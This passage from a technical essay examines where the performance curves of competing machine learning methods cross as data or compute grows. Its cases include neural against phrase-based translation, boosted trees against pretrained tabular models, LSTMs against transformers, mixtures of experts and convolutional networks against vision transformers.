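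The test could produce up to 5% false alarms in the worst case, so the overall figure for peaks is not convincing by itself. But the bad behaviour is concentrated in a few methods, where it is too common to be explained by chance. Across all 265 datasets, 74% of the curves were badly behaved for TabNet, a neural network for tables, and 58% for one kind of support vector machine. The figure was 38% for linear discriminant analysis, a classical method closely related to the classifier in which researchers first saw peaking. It was only 1.5% for CatBoost and single decision trees, and 5.3% for logistic regression. A rival that improves steadily could easily cross one of the first three more than once. Repeated crossings are less likely between logistic regression and decision trees, the two methods that Perlich and colleagues compared, though two well-behaved curves can still cross twice if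 their floors differ.

Some bad behaviour came from how researchers prepared the data. Rescaling every feature to between 0 and 1 removed nearly all the peaks from one linear method, but it did little for most others and made a few worse. Yan and colleagues suspect that TabNet's default settings, designed for large datasets, are unsuitable for small ones. They left tuning for future work because it takes so much computation. Both databases therefore show how often curves cross when methods use default settings, which may differ from how often they cross when methods are well tuned.

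### From word choice to machine translation

*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) provided an early example of methods changing rank when trained on far more data than usual. The task was to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "principal" and "principle". Edited text supplies many examples, since the writer has nearly always chosen the right word. Banko and Brill trained four learning methods on up to a billion words, whereas earlier work had used about a million or less.

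The four methods ranked differently at a million words than at a billion. All of them kept improving across the range, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text, and the improvement from additional text was larger than the differences between methods. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers reconsider how much they spent on developing algorithms rather than collecting text. Their results also meant that years of comparisons on a million words had shown which method was best at that size, even though researchers could have used more text.

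Machine translation is a clearer test of where the curves cross, because a second group studied the question again with a better-tuned system. The older approach, *phrase-based translation*, collects short phrases and their translations from bilingual text, then combines them using a language model that scores how fluent the result is. *Neural translation* uses a single network trained to produce the whole sentence. Researchers usually score both with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

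Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained neural and phrase-based systems to translate from English to Spanish on between 0.4 million and 386 million words. With the least data, the neural system had a BLEU score of 1.6, too low to be useful, while the phrase-based system scored 16.4. With 24 million words, the neural system led by 25.7 to 24.7, and with the full data by 31.1 to 28.4. Neural translation seemed to need many millions of words before it was worth using, which was a problem for the many languages with much less translated text.

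Even this one experiment had two crossing points. Phrase-based systems can easily use additional text in the target language alone, and Koehn and Knowles also tested one with a larger language model built from such text. The neural system overtook that one only somewhere between about 100 million and 200 million words, roughly eight times as many as it needed to overtake the phrase-based system without the larger language model.

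Sennrich and Zhang (2019) moved the crossing point toward smaller datasets in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*. They suspected that the neural systems in such comparisons had settings meant for large datasets. They compared a phrase-based German-to-English system with two neural ones on training sets of 100,000 to 3.2 million words. Their untuned neural system reproduced the familiar result, scoring zero on the smallest set and 25.7 on the largest, still slightly behind the phrase-based system's 26.6.

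They then adapted the neural system to small datasets. The network had been using a vocabulary of about 14,000 word fragments, many of them too rare in a small corpus to learn, so they cut it to 2,000. They also used smaller batches, several improvements that had become standard, and a much stronger form of *dropout*, which randomly disables parts of the network or hides words during training to keep it from memorising the examples. No single change was enough, but together the changes raised the score on 100,000 words from zero to 16.6, just above the phrase-based system's 15.9, and on 3.2 million words to 32.8.

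In this setting, tuning moved the crossing from above 3.2 million words to 100,000 or fewer, a factor of more than 30. These word counts are not directly comparable with those of Koehn and Knowles, who used a different language pair and different text. Sennrich and Zhang also gave the phrase-based system no additional text for its language model. With such text, that system might have kept its lead for longer, so the narrow win at 100,000 words is weaker evidence than the large one at 3.2 million.

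A crossing point thus depends on the two systems being compared, including their settings and the data each can use. The claim that neural translation needs tens of millions of words described one network from 2017, but people mistook it for a fact about neural translation in general. The direction of the crossing depended much less on these details. In both studies the neural system gained on its rival as the data grew, and tuning changed how much data it needed to take the lead but not which method led on large datasets.

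Tuning also matters for the counts from classification. Perlich and colleagues used default settings for their trees. They varied one important setting on a large, noisy dataset and their conclusions didn't change, but this check was small compared with what Sennrich and Zhang did. With thorough tuning, some of the 15 crossings would probably move, and a few might leave the measured range.

### Boosted trees, neural networks and pretrained models on tables

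On *tabular data*, meaning spreadsheets with a row for each example and a column for each feature, the crossing is moving while both boosted trees and neural networks are still improving. For years, boosted trees were the usual choice. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) found that boosted trees beat neural networks on datasets of around 10,000 rows, even after tuning. *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh and colleagues, 2023) compared 19 methods on 176 datasets and found that, on many of them, the choice between the two families mattered less than light tuning of the boosted trees.

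TabPFN, a newer competitor, is a network trained in advance on millions of artificial datasets. Given a new table, it reads the labelled rows as input and predicts the missing labels without further training. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) reported that the second version of TabPFN beat all earlier methods by a wide margin on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. In 2.8 seconds, it outperformed a combination of the strongest rivals tuned for four hours.

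This reverses the usual pattern, in which the simple method leads on small datasets and the complicated one on large ones. TabPFN is far more complicated than a boosted tree, but it was trained in advance on millions of artificial datasets, so it doesn't have to learn everything from the new table. That training gives it reasonable assumptions about what tables look like, which help most when there are few rows. A learning curve counts only the rows of the new table, not the artificial datasets.

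*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a continually updated benchmark that initially covered 51 datasets, found that pretrained models did best on the smaller datasets. Boosted trees remained strong, but neural networks trained from scratch had caught up with them when given more time and combined into ensembles. Yan and colleagues similarly report that CatBoost is among the best methods with default settings, while the neural network RealMLP reaches the top after tuning and ensembling.

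Yan and colleagues' own database gives a rough comparison by dataset size. CatBoost and RealMLP did well both on the 200 datasets with fewer than 10,000 training examples and on the 65 with more, while TabNet was competitive only on the larger ones. TabPFN's second version led on the smaller datasets, some of which its developers had used in designing it. It supports no more than 10,000 training rows, so it could not be included on the larger ones. Its lead ended at 10,000 rows because of that limit, and no one had measured a rival's curve crossing its own.

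In November 2025 Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, released version 2.5, which raised the model's intended limit to 50,000 rows. According to the company, it beat XGBoost, another popular version of boosted trees, on every classification dataset in its comparison with up to 10,000 rows, and on 87% of larger ones with up to 100,000. XGBoost ran with default settings, which makes the result less impressive, but the company also reported a substantial lead over tuned trees on TabArena. *TabICLv2* (2026), by Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, presented a rival pretrained model that beat a tuned version of TabPFN-2.5 on TabArena without being tuned itself. It could also handle tables with a million rows.

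In early 2025 it was reasonable to recommend pretrained models for up to 10,000 rows and boosted trees beyond that. A year later the boundary was several times higher, and it was no longer clear at what size boosted trees became more accurate, if they did. Most of this evidence compares different datasets, so it can't show how often the curves cross on a single table as rows are added. Measuring that would require training tuned versions of all three kinds of method on increasingly large subsets of the same large tables.

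## Recurrent networks and transformers compared across scales

Until 2017, the best language models were mostly recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. Transformers replaced them within a few years, but most measurements don't show the two methods' performance curves crossing. Wherever researchers have compared the classic recurrent network, the LSTM, with the transformer across a range of sizes, the transformer has led and its lead has grown. Newer recurrent networks do much better, and in one experiment a modified LSTM overtook a transformer.

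### How each network reads text

An LSTM (short for "long short-term memory") has a memory, which is a list of numbers of fixed length, and updates it after every token. In the version that Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, start from, the update is

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + (1 − f_t) · z_t

where c_t is the memory after token t and z_t is new content, which the network computes from the token and its own previous output. The "forget gate" f_t, a number between 0 and 1 for each entry in the memory, sets how much of the old content stays. The network computes f_t as well, so it can learn when to keep something and when to overwrite it.

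A transformer keeps a separate record of every token in its *context*, the stretch of text it can see. Its attention mechanism compares the current token with each earlier one and averages their records, giving more weight to those that seem relevant. A token 1,000 places back is as easy to reach as the previous one. But the work per token grows with the length of the context, so the total work of attention grows with the square of that length. An LSTM does the same amount of work on every token.

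The LSTM's update makes long contexts hard to use. If f_t stays at 0.98, 13% of an old entry is left after 100 tokens and about two billionths after 1,000. The network can keep f_t closer to 1, but then 1 − f_t is tiny and the memory takes in hardly anything new. Memory also grows more slowly than the parameter count. Doubling an LSTM's width doubles the size of its memory but quadruples the size of the matrices that compute the update, so 100 times the parameters provide only about 10 times the memory.

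LSTMs are also slow to train because they have to finish one token before starting the next, while a transformer can process a whole passage at once. Processing tokens in parallel doesn't change the number of operations, so comparing the two by training compute leaves out one of the main practical reasons for switching to transformers.

### Comparisons from 2017 to 2021

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, compared it with earlier translation systems. On English to German, the smaller of its two transformers scored 27.3 BLEU after about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of training. Google's LSTM-based system scored 24.6 with seven times as much compute, and a combination of several such systems scored 26.3 with 55 times as much compute as the transformer. On English to French, however, the smaller transformer scored below the single LSTM system.

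In a 2021 debate about how suddenly AI might advance, one participant used these results to check a claim that transformers had brought a 10- to 100-fold gain. The estimates ranged from no speedup to more than 300-fold, depending on the calculation, and differed greatly between the two languages. Measuring a compute-equivalent gain requires two systems of equal quality, but the 2017 results contain only one or two systems of each kind, at different levels of quality. Google's system also used a form of attention alongside its LSTMs, so the comparison didn't test LSTMs alone.

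In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers over a range of sizes, using the same web text and a context of 1,024 tokens. For a given number of parameters, excluding those that store the vocabulary, transformers had lower loss, and the gap was wider for larger networks. LSTMs predicted tokens early in the context about as well as transformers did but predicted later ones less well, which helps explain the gap. Their predictions stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens of context, while the transformers' predictions kept improving throughout. The size of the transformers' lead therefore depends on the length of the test passages. These results are consistent with LSTMs having trouble retaining old information.

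Parameter counts are a fairer basis for comparison here than they often are. Both designs use about the same amount of compute per parameter for each token, so networks with the same number of parameters, trained on the same amount of text, use similar total compute, excluding attention. Attention adds little compute when the context is short and the network is wide.

Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, fitted separate curves for transformers and LSTMs trained to predict upcoming sound in speech, with model size and training data each varied about a hundredfold. The exponent for compute was 0.197 for the transformer and 0.167 for the LSTM. If both curves approach the same floor, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain grows about 1.5-fold each time its compute grows tenfold. However, the best networks had a loss of about 0.32, close to the estimated floor of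 about 0.30, so the task left little room to measure how far apart the two designs might get on a harder one.

### Curves for both designs by training compute

The widening gap that Gundlach and colleagues reported in 2025 comes from an experiment with very small networks. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on web text, using 40 tokens per parameter. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the largest runs used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the transformer and 10¹⁷ for the LSTM. That is around a millionth of the 2 × 10²³ FLOP they take as the frontier in 2025.

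Their LSTM followed a recipe published in 2017. They trained a modern transformer and a "retro" one without four later refinements, which made it closer to the original design. They tested eight learning rates at each of 11 network widths, using 5% of the usual amount of text, and estimated the best rate at each width. They then fitted a separate trend for each design and used it to set the learning rate at every size.

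They fitted all three curves with the same floor of 1.9, so that L = 1.9 + A/C^γ.

| Network | A | Exponent γ |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The retro transformer's exponent is almost as large as the modern transformer's. So the steeper curve came with the switch from LSTM to transformer, and the later refinements made it only slightly steeper.

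The next table works out what these formulas imply. Since the published exponents are rounded, the gains are approximate.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Transformer's loss | LSTM's loss with the same compute | Compute the LSTM needs to match the transformer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 7.2 | 7.2 | 10¹³ | 1 |
| 10¹⁵ | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁶ | 4.7 | 5.3 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 15 |
| 10¹⁷ | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 37 |
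| 10¹⁹ | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2 × 10²¹ | 220 |

The gain grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute, compared with 1.5-fold in the speech study.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay published in August 2026, gives slightly different numbers for the experiment. It reports gains of about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP, 28 at 10¹⁷, and 91 at the compute used for the first transformers in 2017, while the latest version of the paper has 7.9, 29 and 77. The 7.9 comes from the fitted curves at a loss of 5.3, which a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. A direct comparison of individual training runs gives 5.9.

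Forethought describes only the 2017 figure as extrapolated, but the middle figure, a 29-fold gain, also depends on extending the LSTM's curve. The matching LSTM would need roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP or more, and the largest LSTM in the experiment had about a tenth of that. Without extending the LSTM's curve, the fits support a gain of at most about 14. A gain of 77 requires extending both curves.

"The gain at 10¹⁷ FLOP" is also ambiguous, because the gain depends on scale and the two networks being compared use different amounts of compute. The fitted gain is 37 if the transformer uses 10¹⁷ FLOP, but 14 if the LSTM does.

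### Whether the LSTM ever leads

The two fitted curves have the same floor but different exponents, so they must cross exactly once, at about 10¹³ FLOP. Below that point, the formulas give the LSTM the lower loss. But the fitted range starts at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a thousand times higher than the crossing.

The crossing is probably an artefact of the formulas. At 40 tokens per parameter, 10¹³ FLOP is enough to train a network with about 200,000 parameters. The experiment's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the network could store only four numbers for each token and would have no parameters left for processing text. Its predicted loss is about 7.2, compared with 10.8 for guessing evenly among all the tokens. Nobody would build such a model, and there is no reason to think a power law would describe it. The location of the crossing is also uncertain. Changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter,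 with the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, could move the crossing as low as 10¹² FLOP or as high as 4 × 10¹³.

The curves didn't cross in this experiment. The transformer led at every budget in the fitted range, and its lead widened as the budget grew. A researcher who compared the two designs at the smallest budget would have chosen the right one but greatly underestimated its advantage at larger budgets. By contrast, a researcher who compared the previous section's decision trees and logistic regression on a small dataset would often have chosen the wrong method.

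The fits also give no reason to expect the LSTM to take the lead at some larger scale. That would require the transformer to have the higher loss floor, and the LSTM's weakness with long contexts suggests, if anything, that the LSTM's floor is higher. When Gundlach and colleagues fitted a separate floor for each design, all three estimates were close to 1.9, but most of the measured losses were above 4, so the estimates can't rule out a moderate difference.

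### How good the LSTM baseline was

If an LSTM's settings became less suitable as it grew, that alone could widen its gap with transformers. Gundlach and colleagues used single-layer LSTMs, whereas their transformers gained layers as they grew wider. They checked this choice by training two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every scale and had a smaller exponent. This is good evidence that one layer was right for networks of this size, but it doesn't show that one layer would still be best with a thousand times the compute.

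The 2017 recipe also included dropout, which was removed after a test on one small LSTM gave a loss of 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without. That result makes sense because these networks saw plenty of fresh text and had little chance to memorise it.

The handling of context may have hurt the LSTM more. The passages were 128 tokens long, but the LSTM was trained by tracing errors back through only 32 tokens. It therefore had little chance to learn longer links, while the transformer could learn links across the whole passage. But 128 tokens is very short by modern standards, and Kaplan's results suggest that longer passages would have widened the transformer's lead, so it isn't clear which way the experiment is biased overall.

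The range of compute is a bigger limitation. The LSTM's exponent depends on runs from about 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a tenfold range, and the paper extends the curve to budgets 100,000 times larger. The statistical error on the exponent is only 0.001, but that doesn't include the effect of poor tuning. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. Their estimate of the total gain from all improvements by 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860, around a central value of 3,360.

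The paper acknowledges that better settings could narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers, or even change the exponents. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but published very little on how to scale LSTMs. Such uneven effort can make a comparison misleading. For example, the paper notes that transformers trained with SGD, a simple optimiser, long seemed far worse than those trained with the standard one, until other researchers found settings that closed most of the gap.

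Earlier work also gave reason to doubt that architecture changes exponents much. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 translation study in which Bansal and colleagues found that error fell with data at similar rates for transformers and a transformer-LSTM hybrid. But the hybrid still had attention, so it may have kept whatever makes the transformer's curve steeper.

The studies make it very likely that the classic LSTM falls further behind the transformer as compute grows, since three groups found this on different data and at different sizes. The rate is much less certain, and the gains in the hundreds or thousands depend almost entirely on it.

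### xLSTM

If recurrence itself were the problem, every recurrent network should fall behind in the same way. The xLSTM, a 2024 redesign of the LSTM, tests this. Its larger versions store memory in a matrix, which holds far more than the original LSTM's list of numbers, and use an update that the hardware can compute for many tokens in parallel.

Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, trained 380 xLSTMs and 292 transformers of a standard 2023 design, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP per run. This compute range is much wider than Gundlach's and starts above it. At every compute budget, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best transformer. The team developed the xLSTM and includes Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the original LSTM, so it had an interest in the result. But it trained both designs by the same recipe, and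 its estimate of how fast the best transformer size grows with compute matched an independent study's.

The xLSTM led throughout, but the transformer's loss fell slightly faster. Beck and colleagues fitted pure power laws at several ratios of training tokens to parameters. The last column shows what their exponents imply for the xLSTM's compute-equivalent gain.

| Tokens per parameter | xLSTM's exponent | Transformer's exponent | Fall in the xLSTM's gain with each tenfold increase in compute |
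|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 13% |
| 44 | 0.046 | 0.048 | 9% |
| 110 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 5% |
| 220 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 5% |
| 550 | 0.047 | 0.049 | 9% |

Taken literally, these exponents mean that the transformer eventually overtakes the xLSTM, but the crossing point could be almost anywhere. For example, an xLSTM with an initial 1.5-fold gain would keep its lead for about three more factors of ten if the gain fell by 13% with each one, and for about eight if it fell by 5%. The differences are also small enough that imperfect tuning could explain them.

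The reason for the xLSTM's lead suggests that the curves might approach each other without crossing. Beck and colleagues found that the best xLSTMs and transformers had about the same loss at the same number of parameters. The xLSTM was ahead because it uses less compute on context, so it can have more parameters for the same total compute. At a fixed context length, this advantage shrinks as the network gets wider. By a formula from Kaplan and colleagues, attention adds a fraction of about n/(12d) to the rest of a transformer's compute, where n is the context length and d is the network's width. With the study's main context of 8,192 tokens, that is 67% for a width of 1,024 but only 17% for a width of 4,096.

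The extra computation that attention requires therefore matters less as networks grow, and the transformer should catch up somewhat even if it learns no better than the xLSTM. That would give the transformer a slightly larger fitted exponent, but its disadvantage would shrink towards zero without becoming a lead. If developers lengthen the context as they enlarge their networks, the xLSTM's advantage need not shrink at all. The study also tested contexts of 2,048 and 16,384 tokens, and the xLSTM's advantage was greatest with the longest context.

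These results all concern average loss. Beck and colleagues did not test how the two designs scale on particular tasks, such as finding one detail in a long document, where a fixed-size memory should be weakest. They also compared the xLSTM only with ordinary transformers, leaving out mixtures of experts and hybrids that combine attention with recurrence.

### A modified LSTM that overtakes a transformer

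The xLSTM differs so much from the original LSTM that its success is weak evidence about the older design. Danieli and colleagues at Apple stayed closer to the original. Their method guesses the network's state after every token in a passage, then corrects all the guesses at once. Three rounds of correction were enough, which made it practical to train LSTMs with up to 7 billion parameters, hundreds of times larger than those in Gundlach's experiment.

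To keep the calculation manageable, they simplified the LSTM so that each memory entry depends on its own past and no longer on the other entries. They also placed it inside a modern network that combines some parts from Mamba, another recent recurrent design, with the kind of layers that a transformer has between its attention layers. They trained each network on about 20 to 26 tokens per parameter. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

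| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP, by 6NT) | Transformer's perplexity | Modified LSTM's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 17.00 | 18.40 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 12.90 | 13.11 |
| 2.9 billion | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 10.97 | 10.87 |
| 7 billion | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 9.55 | 9.16 |

The transformer is ahead at small sizes and the LSTM at large ones, the opposite of what most people would expect. The curves cross between 1.4 and 2.9 billion parameters. Danieli and colleagues don't call this a crossing and say that the gaps between designs stayed stable with scale, but the LSTM went from 8% worse than the transformer to 4% better, gaining at every step up in size.

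This result is uncertain for several reasons. Each number comes from a single network, the best of a small search over learning rates and one other setting. At 7 billion parameters, the recurrent networks trained more smoothly than the transformer, which may mean the transformer's settings were poor at that size. The result also varies with the measure. On WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, the largest transformer still beat the largest LSTM by 61% to 58%.

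The crossing point moves if performance is plotted against chip time. Each training step took the LSTM 50% longer than the transformer at 2.9 billion parameters and 38% longer at 7 billion. With that extra time, the transformer would probably have stayed ahead up to 2.9 billion parameters, where the LSTM led by only 1%. Going from 1.4 to 2.9 billion parameters with four times the compute had lowered the transformer's perplexity by 15%. At 7 billion, the LSTM would probably still be ahead, but by less.

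The two studies of newer designs show opposite trends. In the Apple experiment, both the modified LSTM and Mamba gained on the transformer as the networks grew, while in the xLSTM study the transformer gained slightly on the recurrent network. The Apple team used a context of 2,048 tokens, where attention takes little compute, so the compute saved by avoiding attention can't explain why its recurrent networks pulled ahead. Either these networks learn better at large sizes or the large transformer was poorly tuned. Repeating the 7-billion-parameter runs with a wider search over the transformer's settings would help decide between these explanations.

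## Predicted crossings that moved, failed to appear or reversed

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten kinds of language model with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. They included ordinary transformers, mixtures of experts, networks built on convolutions, and the Performer, which uses an approximation of attention that needs less computation. The best design at one size was often not the best at another. The ordinary transformer wasn't always the best, but it improved most dependably as it grew.

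In the four comparisons below, extending the early curves suggested a winner, but later experiments changed that forecast, usually by varying something the early experiments had held fixed.

### Mixtures of experts and dense networks

A *dense* transformer uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture of experts, a small router sends each token through only a few of the model's blocks, called experts, so the total number of parameters can grow many times over with hardly any extra computation. The *active* parameters are the ones that process a given token.

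Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models with 15 million to 1.3 billion active parameters and up to 512 experts. Adding experts helped at every size, but it helped large models less. Apart from a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, their fitted law is

log L = a·log N + b·log E + c·log N·log E + d

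where L is the loss, N the number of active parameters and E the number of experts. The slope of log L against log E is b + c·log N. Since b is negative and c is positive, the slope shrinks towards zero as N grows. On the slopes fitted at each size with the best router, 64 experts lower the loss by about 14% at 15 million active parameters and by about 8% at 1.3 billion.

The benefit disappears where log N = −b/c. Clark and colleagues calculated that this would happen at 937 billion active parameters for their best router, and at 85 and 83 billion for two others. Even the lowest of these figures is more than 60 times the largest size in the fit. They warned that an error in the second decimal place of b could change these figures by orders of magnitude. The published coefficients, rounded to three decimals, give 32 billion instead of 85 billion for one router and about 215 billion instead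 of 83 billion for another. They also trained one model with 7 billion active parameters, which still clearly beat its dense counterpart.

The forecast assumed a fixed training length, since every model saw 130 billion tokens whatever its size. That is about 8,700 tokens per active parameter for the smallest models and 100 for the largest, but it would be only 0.14 for a model with 937 billion active parameters. Training a dense model efficiently takes roughly 20 tokens per parameter. A shortage of data hurts mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones, because each expert learns only from the tokens that the router sends it. Clark and colleagues saw a hint of this when they trained their smallest models on four times as much text. The loss fell by 0.05 for the dense model and by 0.07 for the one with 512 experts. They expected longer training to push the cutoff to larger models. *Towards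 a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists five earlier laws for such models, and Clark's is the only one that leaves out the amount of data.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied the training length from 16 to 130 billion tokens. They also varied the size of the experts, which Clark and colleagues had kept equal to the corresponding layer of a dense model. Splitting each expert into G smaller ones, and using G times as many per token, keeps the computation about the same but gives the router finer choices. From over 100 runs, they fitted

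- mixture of experts: L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147
- dense: L = 0.47 + 16.3/N^0.126 + 26.7/D^0.127

where D is the number of training tokens and N now counts all parameters, including those of idle experts. When they chose the best model size, training length and expert size for each budget, the mixture's advantage grew. A mixture trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matched a dense model trained with 20 times as much, and beyond 10²⁵ FLOP the predicted gain exceeded 40. The second figure is a very long extrapolation, since their largest mixtures used only about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the usual estimate.

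Krajewski and colleagues attribute Clark's forecast to the fixed training length. They argue that if both kinds of model keep growing without more text, both end up badly undertrained and the dense one performs better. But their own formulas don't reproduce that crossing. With 130 billion tokens and a trillion active parameters, the formulas predict a loss of 1.73 for a mixture with 64 full-sized experts and 2.01 for the dense model. The two studies' laws must therefore differ in more than their treatment of training length. Expert size explains little of the difference, because splitting each expert into 16 lowers the model-size term by only about 8%.

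A later experiment supports the explanation more directly. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) did over 2,000 training runs for *Slicing and Dicing*. Even poorly configured mixtures often beat dense models at 50 million or more active parameters, but mixtures consistently failed to do so at 10 or 20 million. When they trained the 10-million-parameter models on 20 times as much data and the 20-million-parameter models on five times as much, the results resembled those at 50 million. Clark's smallest models were about as small, but they had plenty of text, and their experts helped a great deal. So the amount of training seems to matter more than the size of the model. In Li's experiments, the dense model leads on small budgets and the mixture on larger ones, which is the opposite of the order Clark predicted.

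In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues trained over 300 models, tuning the learning rate and batch size separately for each design because mixture-of-experts models work best with larger batches. They too found that the gain grows with compute. For a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time, their formula gives a gain of between 4 and 5 at 10²⁰ FLOP and just over 7 at 10²² FLOP.

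They tested this with a mixture-of-experts model that had 0.85 billion active parameters out of 17.5 billion. After training on a trillion tokens, it reached a slightly lower loss than a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text, using less than a seventh of the compute. Its training run used about 17 times as much compute as the largest runs used to fit the formula, so the result tested how well the formula extrapolates. But neither model's compute was split optimally between size and data, so the test doesn't directly measure the gain between two optimally trained models.

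The two studies' estimates of the gain at 10²⁰ FLOP differ by a factor of more than four, but in both the gain rises with scale. Forethought points out that Gundlach and colleagues had counted mixtures of experts as a constant twofold gain. Clark's forecast may still hold for the case it specified, enormous models trained on 130 billion tokens, but nobody has a reason to build such a model.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

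A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A vision transformer splits the image into patches and processes them like tokens in a sentence, so it has to learn most of these regularities from data. The convolutional network should therefore lead on small datasets and lose some of its advantage on large ones.

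Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, found this pattern when they trained transformers and ResNets, the standard convolutional networks, on datasets of 1.3 million, 14 million and 303 million labelled images, then adapted them to standard tests. After training on the smallest dataset, the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. After training on the largest, a transformer scored 87.76% on ImageNet, the usual test of image classification, against 87.54% for a large ResNet that had taken more than 14 times as much chip time to train. In tests on random subsets of the largest dataset, a small transformer did much worse than a comparable ResNet when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more, which puts the crossing for those two models roughly between these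 sizes.

The paper concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias" (the assumptions built into a design). Many researchers took this to mean that convolutional networks could not compete on web-scale datasets.

Better training soon changed the result on small datasets. Dosovitskiy's 86-million-parameter transformer had scored 77.9% when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone. *Training Data-Efficient Image Transformers* (Touvron and colleagues, 2020) trained essentially the same network on the same images with a different recipe that relied heavily on distorting and mixing the images, and the network scored 83.1%. Large convolutional networks still led without extra data, at around 86%, but much of the transformer's apparent need for huge datasets had come from how people trained it.

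Convolutional networks also gained from new training recipes. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) started from a ResNet and changed it step by step to resemble a transformer, while keeping its convolutions. The modern training recipe alone raised the accuracy of a 2015 design from 76.1% to 78.8%. With the design changes as well, ConvNeXt reached 82.0%, compared with 81.3% for a transformer of similar size. The 2020 comparison had therefore tested transformers against an outdated version of convolutional networks.

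*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) tested the claim about large datasets. The team trained NFNets, a family of convolutional networks, on about 4 billion labelled images, with compute budgets from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 AI chips. The loss followed a power law in compute throughout this range. The table compares their largest network with transformers that other groups had trained on a similar set of 3 billion images. Smith and colleagues estimated the transformers' training times.

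| Network | Type | Training time (TPU-v4 core hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The two designs perform about equally at these budgets, and a change to the fine-tuning brought the NFNet to 90.4%. The comparison is only approximate, because the training data differed and the NFNets had been optimised for this chip. Accuracies near 90% on ImageNet also leave little room for one design to do much better than the other. The result is evidence against the belief that convolutional networks fall far behind at scale, but it doesn't rule out a modest difference on harder tasks.

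*CoAtNet* (2021) had already combined convolutions with attention and done better than either design alone. One version matched ViT-G/14's 90.45% with 1.5 times less computation, and a larger one reached 90.88%. A forecast made in 2020 by extending the curves for pure transformers and pure convolutional networks would not have included this network.

In recent comparisons, the type of pretraining often matters more than the type of network. *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) describes an entry in a contest to label every pixel of outdoor scenes. A transformer with 3 billion parameters, pretrained on labelled images, scored 66.05%. A ConvNeXt, which is a convolutional network, scored 70.40% after learning from DINOv3, a large model trained without labels. With a different kind of pretraining, the ConvNeXt scored 68.64%. DINOv3's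 own transformer, with 840 million parameters, scored 74.68%. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) describes convolutional networks as still strong and widely used in factory inspection, where defects are small and precise location matters.

The crossing from 2020 also appeared on a very different measure. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) tested how well the internal states of over 600 image networks predict recordings from the brains of people and monkeys. A convolutional network modelled on the visual cortex was well ahead of the transformers when pretraining was limited. Transformers could overtake it with more pretraining, but the differences between designs shrank as all of them approached a plateau, so the new leader may have only a small lead after such a crossing.

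### Linear-time models and full attention

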